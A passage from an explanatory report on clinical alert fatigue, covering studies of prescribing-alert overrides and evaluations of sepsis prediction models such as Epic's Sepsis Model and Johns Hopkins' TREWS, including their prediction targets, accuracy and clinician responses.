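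If overload was the cause, clinicians should have accepted fewer alerts when they had more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The researchers measured workload by the number of patients and visits per year, and complexity mainly by how many other illnesses the patients had and how many alerts appeared per visit. They couldn't check over a million alerts for relevance, so they estimated uninformative alerts by counting those the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. If desensitisation was the cause, acceptance of a new reminder should have peaked soon after its launch and then declined.

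The results favoured overload, although clinicians who saw more patients accepted reminders about as often as those who saw fewer. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. For example, if clinicians who get three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, the model predicts that otherwise similar clinicians who get four would accept 14%.

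The researchers found little sign of desensitisation. They could follow only six new reminders, and only the one for flu vaccination peaked early and then declined. They thought this was probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. The drug warnings were less useful for testing either explanation, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the rate could hardly fall further.

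These numbers are weaker evidence of overload than they appear, because overriding may cause repeats as well as result from them. A reminder about an overdue test presumably comes back at the next visit unless the clinician orders the test. Clinicians who dismiss a lot of reminders would then receive more reminders and more repeats, even if neither affected them. Repeats are also an awkward measure of overload, since desensitisation is supposed to come from seeing the same message again.

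The test could have missed desensitisation that had already happened. These clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they might have stopped paying attention to reminders in general long before the six new ones arrived. In that case, there would have been no early peak to find.

Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, did find that doctors responded less over time. For 36 weeks, 178 doctors received alerts asking them to refer suitable patients to a clinical trial. Their response rate fell by 2.7% with each time period, but was still between 30% and 40% at the end. Ancker and colleagues describe this as a fall of about 2.7% per week, from about 50% to about 35%. If the 2.7% is relative, the period can't be a week, because 36 weekly declines would take the rate from 50% to about 19%. Two-week periods would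 fit much better.

Referrals fell faster than responses. They dropped from about 33% to 9%, according to Health Data Management's *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations*. Many doctors were still answering the alert after they had largely stopped referring patients, so a hospital that tracked only responses would have missed most of the change. Fatigue may not fully explain the drop, because doctors could also have run out of suitable patients to refer. Doctors can also ignore an alert that recruits for research with a clearer conscience than one about a patient's safety.

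Desensitisation therefore seems to happen with some alerts, though slowly, and Ancker and colleagues' six reminders are too few to rule it out. Their advice to cut repeated alerts for the same patient is sensible under either explanation.

### Why an override is not an error

A doctor who overrides an allergy alert often knows something the rule doesn't account for. At the Alabama hospital, 70% of the allergy alerts were for a drug the patient had already received. Some of those earlier doses may have caused the reaction that led to the allergy entry. But in 52% of all alerts, the patient had received the drug after someone recorded the allergy, which is better evidence that the patient could tolerate it. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could potentially suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts safely, though the lower figure is the safer target.

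Researchers have clinicians or pharmacists review patients' charts to find out how many overrides are justified. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covers 23 studies of overrides, many of which included such reviews. The ranges below come from the individual results listed in the paper, which differ in places from the ranges in its summary.

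| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were nearly always reasonable, so hospitals could start by cutting back those alerts. Doctors overrode kidney and drug-interaction alerts about as often, but those overrides were much less consistently reasonable. The override rate is therefore a poor guide to which alerts doctors are wrong to ignore.

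Even clinicians who override many alerts are often right to do so. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 primary care clinicians with the highest override rates, and judged 68% of them appropriate. But the remaining 158 included 45 that risked a sharp fall in blood pressure and 34 that risked serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

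Inappropriate overrides seem to be more dangerous than appropriate ones. One intensive care study in Poly and colleagues' review found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. For kidney alerts, the rates were 30.8 and zero. These figures may exaggerate the danger if reviewers could see what happened to the patient afterwards, because an override looks worse when the patient has come to harm. Van der Sijs's review covers both appropriate and inappropriate overrides, and the three studies in it that looked for harm found adverse events after 2% to 6% of them. Reviewers in two of those studies judged very few of the events preventable.

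Most of this research examines only the alerts that doctors override, so it misses the cases where doctors were wrong to follow an alert. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) assessed both the alert and the response in 382 cases from the Seoul hospital's emergency department.

| | Response appropriate | Response inappropriate | Undecided |
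|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Only 28 of the alerts (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and 340 of those overrides (96%) were appropriate, but the other 15 were more than half of the relevant alerts. A hospital could therefore correctly conclude that its doctors almost always made the right choice if it audited only overrides, or that they missed most of the important alerts if it audited the relevant ones. In eight cases, doctors wrongly followed an irrelevant alert.

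Park and colleagues chose 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently overrode, so their sample makes the alerts look worse than average. Their reviewers agreed only moderately about whether an alert was relevant (0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) and less about whether the response was appropriate (0.28). In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers scored between 0.79 and 0.97.

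### What the click leaves out

Logs are a good record of how often people override alerts, when they do it and who they are. In New York, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings and doctors 0.2%. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to clear common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Clinicians overrode 37% of these alerts, but the rate was 4% in emergency care and 57% in rheumatology. The overall rate stayed between 34% and 40% every year from 2020 to 2024, so override rates don't always rise over time.

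Even the basic count of overrides can be wrong, though. According to the Seoul hospital's logs, doctors accepted 182 of the 382 alerts that Park and colleagues reviewed. But the charts showed that many of these doctors had ordered the same drug again for the same patient within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides raised the total from 200 to 355, so at least 155 of the 182 recorded acceptances (85%) were not real. Some of the doctors may have reconsidered the warning before reordering, but others had probably just worked around it. Cha and colleagues' figure of 61.9% came from the same hospital's logs and is probably too low for the same reason.

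The reasons doctors select are even less reliable. At the Alabama hospital, the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 43%. Doctors chose "Allergy information not correct" for fewer than 1% of overrides, even though most of the alerts were for drugs the patient had already received. Some of the hospital's doctors told Masud and colleagues that they expect these alerts and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. In Boston, where doctors typed their reasons, some entered a single letter. In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that many menu options promised an action, such as ordering a test, that the doctor would have to remember to carry out. Other options left the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't see the reason.

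A log also doesn't show whether the doctor read the alert. Van der Sijs began her research after doctors at her hospital in Rotterdam admitted that they frequently overrode alerts without reading them, and one survey in her review found that 22% of general practitioners admitted overriding interaction alerts without checking them. Researchers can get a clue by combining the log with patients' histories, because people who read alerts should respond differently to different ones. Clinicians overrode 60% of the painkiller alerts when the patient had taken such drugs before, but only 4% when the patient had not. In Boston, doctors overrode 75% of allergy alerts when the drug exactly matched the recorded allergy, and 89% when it was only a related drug.

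Prescribers in Alabama overrode alerts at almost the same rate whether the patient had received the drug before (98.9%) or not (98.8%). The rate was 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. It is hard to believe that they read and considered each alert. Many of the overrides were probably still correct, because so many of the alerts were irrelevant, but the prescribers seem to have overridden them out of habit. Usage records can contain other clues to whether prescribers considered an alert, such as how long it stayed open.

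### From fixed rules to learned models

*Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018), a review of 69 articles, found that most allergy-checking systems apply fixed rules. Many newer decision aids, including some for sepsis, estimate risk with a model trained on past patients' records. The problems with logs apply equally to these models.

Overrides are harder to judge when the alert comes from a learned model. An alert from a rule has a specific reason, for example that codeine is related to a drug on the patient's allergy list, and a doctor or a later reviewer can check it against the chart. A risk score often comes without a single reason that anyone could check. The doctor may have to examine the patient to find out whether the alert is right, which takes more work and is therefore more tempting to skip.

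Repeated alerts also mean different things in different systems. When an allergy rule fires again for the same patient and the same drug, usually nothing has changed, and a doctor who was right to override it the first time is probably right again. In Ancker and colleagues' study, clinicians who had overridden a drug warning once overrode 99.9% of its repeats. By contrast, a model that monitors a patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests may repeat an alert because the patient has got worse. A doctor who has learned from years of prescribing alerts to dismiss familiar ones could easily dismiss that one too.

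## Sepsis models tested against hospital records

Researchers can compare a model's scores with what happened to thousands of past patients, though they can't easily judge a single dismissed risk score from a patient's chart. Much of this work concerns the Epic Sepsis Model, which *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* calls perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. The tests are relevant to goal mismatch as well as accuracy because they show which patients the model was good at finding.

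### What the model calculates and how it spread

Hospitals have long screened for sepsis with SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome), a checklist that includes temperature, pulse and breathing rate. According to Epic's *For Clinicians, by Clinicians*, patients met the SIRS criteria for many reasons, including pregnancy and labour. Epic wanted a model that would find more of the right patients with fewer alerts.

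Epic developed the first version of its sepsis model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, and released it in 2018. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up points for a patient's demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, test results, medicines and procedures, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The penalty keeps the points small during training, so the model is less likely to pick up coincidental patterns. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes.

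Each hospital sets its own score threshold for alerts. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

Fierce Healthcare reported that by 2021, 170 of Epic's customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model. It was easy to adopt because it came with the record software they already had. Epic also gave hospitals financial incentives to use its algorithms, according to a STAT News investigation summarised in *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds* (Becker's Hospital Review). Employees of several large health systems told STAT that the sepsis model routinely failed to identify sepsis in advance and frequently raised false alarms. Convenience and financial incentives could therefore have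 given a hospital reasons to keep the model running that meant little to the nurses receiving its alerts.

### The Michigan validation and Epic's reply

The Michigan researchers described their 2021 study as the first independent validation of the model. The study covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met a federal surveillance definition, or if it contained a sepsis diagnosis code along with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction within six hours of each other.

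The 63% ranking accuracy mentioned earlier comes from this study. Researchers usually report it as an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported between 0.76 and 0.83 in its own documents. At a threshold of 6, the model missed 67% of the hospitalisations with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations.

Some news reports misstated the main result. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), for example, describes the model as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time. At a threshold of 6, it classified about 80% of hospitalisations correctly. A model that never raised an alert would have done better, at 93%, because so few patients had sepsis.

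Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration". The alerts were hypothetical in that the researchers had excluded hospitalisations eligible for live alerts. But the threshold was the one Michigan used on its wards, and it was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold couldn't have improved the area under the curve, which summarises performance at every threshold. It would have reduced false alarms, but it would also have missed more cases and produced later alerts.

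The company also said that hospitals need to analyse and tune the model before using it. This is sensible advice, though some hospitals told STAT they had to refine the model for at least a year before they saw benefits.

Epic's best argument, as quoted by Jercich, was that the model exists to identify patients who are harder to recognise and might otherwise have been missed, and that it would probably have found 183 of them at Michigan. A warning system should be judged on whether it finds such patients, but those 183 were only about a fifth of the patients whose antibiotics came late or not at all.

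Other hospitals had more encouraging results. Epic pointed to work at the University of Colorado's hospitals, where the model was more accurate than the early warning score already in use. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients in South Carolina that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients, according to Healthcare Innovation.

Evidence about deaths would matter more than any area under the curve, but it is hard to interpret. A before-and-after study published in 2023 reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital once staff had alerts based on the model. It identified sepsis patients from billing codes, so if the alerts led doctors to diagnose more mild cases, the death rate among coded patients would fall even if the alerts saved no lives.

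### A prediction target that came from clinicians

Epic's figures differed from Michigan's partly because the two disagreed about what the model should predict. To train such a model, developers have to label each past patient as having had sepsis or not, and record when any sepsis began. Epic took the labels from hospital billing codes and set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests.

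If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, the hospital probably didn't bill for it, so the training data would count that patient as free of sepsis. The model would then learn to give similar patients lower scores. The model can also learn from clinicians' own actions. Antibiotics were among the first version's inputs, so the score could rise because a doctor had just ordered them, alerting her to sepsis she already suspected.

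Andrew Wong, who led the Michigan study, told MedCity News that the model was essentially learning "which patients will be billed for sepsis". Tech Brew (2021) quoted his colleague Karandeep Singh as saying, "It's essentially trying to predict what physicians are already doing."

This is the clearest candidate for goal mismatch in the research on sepsis alerts, though the mismatch is only partial. If the model had predicted its target perfectly, several hours ahead, it would have brought treatment forward for patients whose sepsis clinicians were going to recognise late. But it would not have flagged patients whose sepsis clinicians never recognised, and a nurse would have needed some other way to find them.

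It also doesn't seem to have come from a conflict between Epic and hospital staff. The company said it wanted to find patients who would otherwise be missed, and nurses and doctors presumably wanted that too. Billing codes were a poor substitute for that aim. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing, which he didn't consider clinically meaningful.

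### Accuracy before treatment begins

If the model depends on clinicians' suspicions, its scores should be less accurate before clinicians act on those suspicions. Kamran and colleagues tested this on 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations between October 2018 and December 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They identified when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood during sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

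They then calculated the model's accuracy three times, using each patient's highest score in a different period.

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only before sepsis criteria and any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

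In the last row, the predictive value is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations with sepsis, so staff who responded to those early alerts would have found about as many cases as by picking patients at random.

The drop from 0.87 to 0.47 probably exaggerates how much the model relied on clinicians. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria within about five hours, whereas patients without it typically stayed for 86 hours. A longer period gives a patient more chances to reach a high score, so ending the measurement early for sepsis patients puts the model at a disadvantage. Using the whole stay favors the model, because patients with sepsis stayed about three times as long as the others.

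The records also contained less information early on. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria.

Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not clinicians' orders. Its area under the curve was 0.60 for predictions made before patients met sepsis criteria and 0.51 for predictions made before treatment, a drop of 0.09. The same change lowered the score of Epic's model by 0.15. As a rough estimate, over half of Epic's drop came from having earlier and scarcer data, and the rest from its use of clinicians' orders.

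An order is also an imperfect sign that someone has recognised sepsis. A lactate test was the first of the four orders in 47% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, and doctors can order one before deciding whether the patient has sepsis, so an alert could still be useful at that point. But when the researchers counted only antibiotics and fluids as treatment, the area under the curve was still only 0.55.

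*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found similar problems with timing at two county emergency departments in Texas. The model's first version raised alerts in 7,183 of 145,885 visits during 2023, and 31% of the visits with alerts involved sepsis. That share was much higher than Michigan's, but the median warning time was zero minutes, and about half of the alerts for sepsis patients came after sepsis had begun. When only sepsis within six hours of an alert was counted, the predictive value fell to 7.6%.

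### Differences between hospitals and the second version

The model's accuracy also varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, with more than 800,000 patient encounters from January 2020 to June 2022. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick people. This model may therefore work less well where sepsis is common, whereas the earlier example of two hospital units assumed that a tool works equally well in both.

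The second version of Epic's sepsis model, from 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The researchers set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, to make the comparison fair.

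| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Area under the curve | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, but the model's predictive value was higher at MetroHealth because it wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. The thresholds differ so much that one hospital couldn't safely copy another's.

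At the same four systems, the first version had a predictive value of 7% to 14%. The second version also did better at detecting sepsis before clinicians acted, a task on which the first had failed. Its area under the curve was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers used only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Among patients it correctly flagged, it was ahead of clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the system.

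Even so, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would substantially reduce their number, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate.

The 60% sensitivity is also generous because the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count available. They did so because Epic advises against using scores from that hour without one. The excluded patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and including them would reduce the share caught there to about 42%.

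*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) reports a separate test at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States. The researchers ran the second version in shadow mode for almost six months, covering 198,494 encounters. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters, and only 11.4% of the flagged encounters involved sepsis. It flagged about 250 patients a day across nine hospitals, and roughly 220 of them didn't have sepsis. The flags were correct no more than half the time at any threshold.

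These results depended on the definition of sepsis. The 11.4% is for Sepsis-3, the definition used to train the second version. The predictive value was 6.8% under the definition US agencies use for quality reporting and 5.9% under the one they use for disease surveillance, each at its own best threshold. A nurse and a quality manager could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake.

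The Mass General Brigham researchers concluded that accuracy was not significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, this holds for scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics. But when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, the area under the curve fell from 0.89 to 0.75 while precision rose, so the result is mixed.

### Is the new target any better?

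Sepsis-3 is a better target than billing codes because it requires evidence of organ failure. But it also requires a suspected infection, which in these records means a clinician ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated therefore don't count as sepsis cases, either in training or when researchers test the model. Part of the original mismatch remains, and these accuracy figures can't show how large it is.

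Sepsis-3 may also put the start of sepsis too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, researchers gave 153 clinicians descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. The median warning at Mass General Brigham came only 3.4 hours before that point. A model could therefore warn before a patient meets the definition but after a doctor would have started treatment. The survey probably overstates the problem, since clinicians reading a case description are less distracted than they would be on a ward and may well guess that it is about sepsis.

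A 2026 meta-analysis of Epic's prediction models found worse overall performance than the newest studies did. It combined 22 studies covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites, and the sepsis model's average area under the curve was 0.65, below the range Epic had reported. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the company replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models and that the current sepsis model had since done well in the four-system validation. That is a fair point about the current model, but it is less reassuring for patients at the many hospitals that still had the old one in 2025.

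### Did anyone observe clinicians ignoring the alerts?

None of these validation studies observed clinicians ignoring alerts. The researchers calculated how many alerts the model raised, or would have raised, and how few were useful. They inferred that staff would suffer alert fatigue, which is plausible but isn't evidence that anyone stopped responding. Staff at Mass General Brigham never saw any alerts, so they couldn't have ignored them.

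The four-system validation measured the model's accuracy but not how staff responded to its alerts. Staff at all four systems had been receiving alerts from the first version, and the only change to their workflow was that the second version now triggered them. Comparing response records from before and after the switch could have shown whether people who had given up on the old alerts noticed that the new ones were better.

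Anecdotes suggest that false alarms distressed some staff, who took them seriously rather than ignoring them. Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, described a patient with a lung disease that made him breathless and raised his heart rate. The software flagged him as possibly septic two or three times a day. According to MedCity News, Habib thought the warnings distressed the nurses, who wondered each time whether they were failing the patient.

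### The COVID-19 surge and Michigan's pause

The best evidence of how staff reacted comes from the University of Michigan's hospital, which paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because nurses said there were too many. The hospital had admitted its first COVID-19 patient three to four weeks earlier.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the number of alerts had gone up. They applied an alert threshold of 6 to scores from four health systems, including Michigan, and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

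| | Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The number of alerts rose by 43% even though there were 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, which removed many of the healthier patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the share of patients with one would have risen to only 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients, or from the model responding differently to a new disease. By the fifth week, the hospitals were getting about 1,500 alerts a day.

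Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been no less accurate than earlier ones. Even correct alerts might have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis. Nurses would also have had less time for the alerts because an unusually large number of patients were very sick.

The nurses explained what was wrong, which Hirschman would call voice, and the hospital responded by openly switching the alerts off, a temporary form of decommissioning. This was therefore not silent disuse. The change may have been easier to complain about than most poor alerts because it was sudden and affected many nurses at once. Michigan also had a committee overseeing its prediction models, so there was somewhere to take complaints.

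Nurses reportedly objected to the number of alerts, not to how Epic had defined sepsis, so the pause is not evidence that they had noticed a goal mismatch. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had found the volume "untenable", but that the study did not quantify alert fatigue. Some nurses may have stopped reading the alerts well before anyone complained, but the study could not show this because it only counted alerts.

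## Records of how clinicians answered sepsis alerts

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University recorded how clinicians responded to each sepsis alert, which the validation studies of Epic's model had not done. Their machine-learning software, TREWS (Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), ran in five hospitals in the Maryland and Washington, D.C. area. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, reported that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts. According to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The difference between these figures depends a lot on what each hospital counted as a response.

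### How a TREWS alert works

TREWS shows an alert as an icon in the clinician's list of patients, and the clinician can keep working without clicking it. Clicking opens a page with the factors behind the alert, the estimated probability of severe sepsis and of death, and the status of the patient's sepsis treatments. The clinician is then asked on that page whether they believe the patient has sepsis now. A nurse can screen the alert first and pass it on. Unlike the first version of Epic's model, TREWS doesn't use antibiotics as an input.

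The developers set the threshold at each hospital to catch 80% of past sepsis cases. Before switching the alerts on, they ran TREWS in shadow mode to check the number of alerts, and meanwhile met local clinicians to explain the tool and recruit champions for it. They then ran a pilot with some of the staff. After the full launch, the team received weekly emails summarising how each unit was responding.

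Henry and colleagues counted an alert as adopted if a doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant entered a judgement, yes or no, on the alert's page. They called the response timely if it came within three hours. This measure is more informative than a count of clicks, but it doesn't show whether the clinician went to see the patient. It also leaves out clinicians who noticed the icon and started treatment without opening the page.

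### What the 89% includes

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 emergency visits and admissions, of which 9,805 (2.1%) involved sepsis. Only one hospital had the system for the full two years, and the last to join had it for 11 months. TREWS flagged 31,591 encounters, and clinicians evaluated 28,243 of them. They evaluated 53% of all alerts within an hour and 73% within three hours.

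Clinicians agreed that the patient had sepsis in 10,644 cases, or 34% of all alerts. They answered no to another 56%, which would count as overrides in most research on prescribing alerts. The same records could therefore support a claim either that clinicians adopted 89% of alerts or that they overrode or ignored two thirds of them.

The answers seem to reflect some thought. Clinicians confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who had sepsis and, by subtraction, about 25% of those for patients who didn't. The Alabama prescribers, by comparison, overrode allergy alerts at almost the same rate whatever the patient's history. But part of the difference between 71% and 25% may be circular, because the researchers identified sepsis cases partly from orders that indicated a suspected infection, and a doctor who has just confirmed sepsis is likely to place such orders.

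The published counts also give a rough picture of what happened to the patients with sepsis:

| Outcome of the alert | Sepsis cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 55% |
| Clinician answered that it was not sepsis | about 2,200 | 22% |
| Nobody entered an answer | about 450 | 5% |
| TREWS never raised an alert | 1,772 | 18% |

If clinicians had answered every alert, it would have affected only about one sepsis case in 20. Wrong dismissals and missed cases were both much more common, though some of the dismissals may have been right at the time because the patient developed sepsis only later.

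The 89% covers the whole study period, so it doesn't show whether clinicians responded less often as time went on. Henry and colleagues found that the share of alerts clinicians confirmed was nearly constant over the hours after an alert, not the months after launch. In Seoul, doctors' override rate began to rise only after about a year. Three of the five TREWS hospitals had the system for 14 months or less, so a similar change there may have had little time to appear.

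### Who answered and who dismissed

To find out what predicted a response, the researchers looked at 3,775 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert and received antibiotics within 24 hours after it. Clinicians answered 3,035 of these alerts (80%) within three hours.

The strongest predictors of a timely answer were characteristics of the clinician. Emergency department staff were 22% more likely than staff on other units to answer in time, and so were clinicians who had recently used TREWS. Clinicians were also more likely to answer during the day shift and for patients over 70. They were less likely to answer if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which fits the overload explanation of alert fatigue. No patient characteristic other than age made a significant difference.

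Henry and colleagues suggest that recent users had become familiar with the system and learned to trust it. But the ratio alone can't show whether this is the reason, because the same pattern would appear if some clinicians had stopped using TREWS for good. They would have no recent use and would keep leaving alerts unanswered.

Patients' symptoms mattered more once a clinician had opened the alert. The researchers examined 2,463 timely answers to alerts for sepsis patients who later had a substantial course of antibiotics. Clinicians had dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). They were more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient was younger, lacked key symptoms of sepsis or was severely ill in general, and if the alert came in the evening or at night. Emergency staff and recent users dismissed fewer alerts.

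This is a problem because a true alert is most useful for patients without the usual symptoms, whose sepsis staff are less likely to suspect already. Yet the clinician has little at the bedside to back up the alert, and only about a quarter of the patients TREWS flagged had sepsis. A clinician can therefore have good reason to dismiss the alerts that are most harmful to miss when they are true.

### Did answering the alert speed up treatment?

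In the study's best-known result, the median time from alert to first antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter (95% confidence interval 1.66 to 2.00) for patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for all the others. The others included patients whose alert a clinician had promptly dismissed, and doctors will be slower to give antibiotics to someone they have just judged not to have sepsis. The better estimate for answering an alert, whether by confirming or dismissing it, is 1.12 hours (0.87 to 1.30).

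Even the 1.12 hours may not be due to TREWS. Clinicians might answer alerts sooner when a patient looks septic or when they have time, and in either case they would also give antibiotics sooner. Henry and colleagues adjusted for the patient's age, symptoms, severity of illness, chronic conditions and possible alternative diagnoses. They also adjusted for the shift, the number of recent alerts and new admissions on the unit, the clinician's department and any previous use of TREWS.

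That list is reasonable, but it doesn't include the clinician's suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will probably open the alert and order antibiotics, and would have ordered them anyway. Admissions to the unit are also a crude measure of how busy one doctor was. One bias may have worked against TREWS, because the researchers left out patients who received no antibiotics within 24 hours of the alert. If ignored alerts were common among those patients, the analysis missed some of the worst delays.

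A companion study by Adams and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison and reported lower mortality among patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial, but the researchers did not randomly assign patients to TREWS.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, showed how such a comparison can go wrong. They took past records of emergency visits from two health systems and invented an alert that fired when a simulated coin landed heads. They assigned 60% of the patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L to a "study" group, as though clinicians had seen the alerts and responded promptly. Everyone else, including all the patients with no lactate test, went into a control group.

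| Health system and group | Median time to antibiotics | Deaths in hospital | Lactate known to be above 2 mmol/L |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, "study" | 2.2 hours | 3.3% | 82% |
| First, control | 4.6 hours | 6.4% | 12% |
| Second, "study" | 1.7 hours | 3.6% | 65% |
| Second, control | 3.3 hours | 5.1% | 12% |

The imaginary alert appeared to speed up antibiotics by 2.4 hours in one system and 1.6 in the other, close to the 1.85 hours for TREWS. The difference in deaths remained after adjusting for age, chronic illness, lactate level and severity. It disappeared only when the researchers adjusted for whether the patient had a lactate result at all, a sign that someone was already investigating.

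This is strong evidence that the bias could be large enough to explain the TREWS results, but weaker evidence that it did, because Nemati and colleagues built an extreme imbalance into their groups. In the study by Adams and colleagues, 75% of patients with prompt confirmation had lactate above 2, compared with 61% of the others. That gap is much smaller than in either row of the table, though missing tests may have been counted differently. Some of the benefit could therefore be real.

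People on both sides had a financial interest. Henry, the senior author Suchi Saria and Johns Hopkins University were entitled to revenue under a licence with Bayesian Health, a company that Saria founded and in which she and the university held equity. Nemati and Shashikumar had co-founded a start-up, Healcisio. These interests don't show which side is right, but they are a reason to want a randomised trial.

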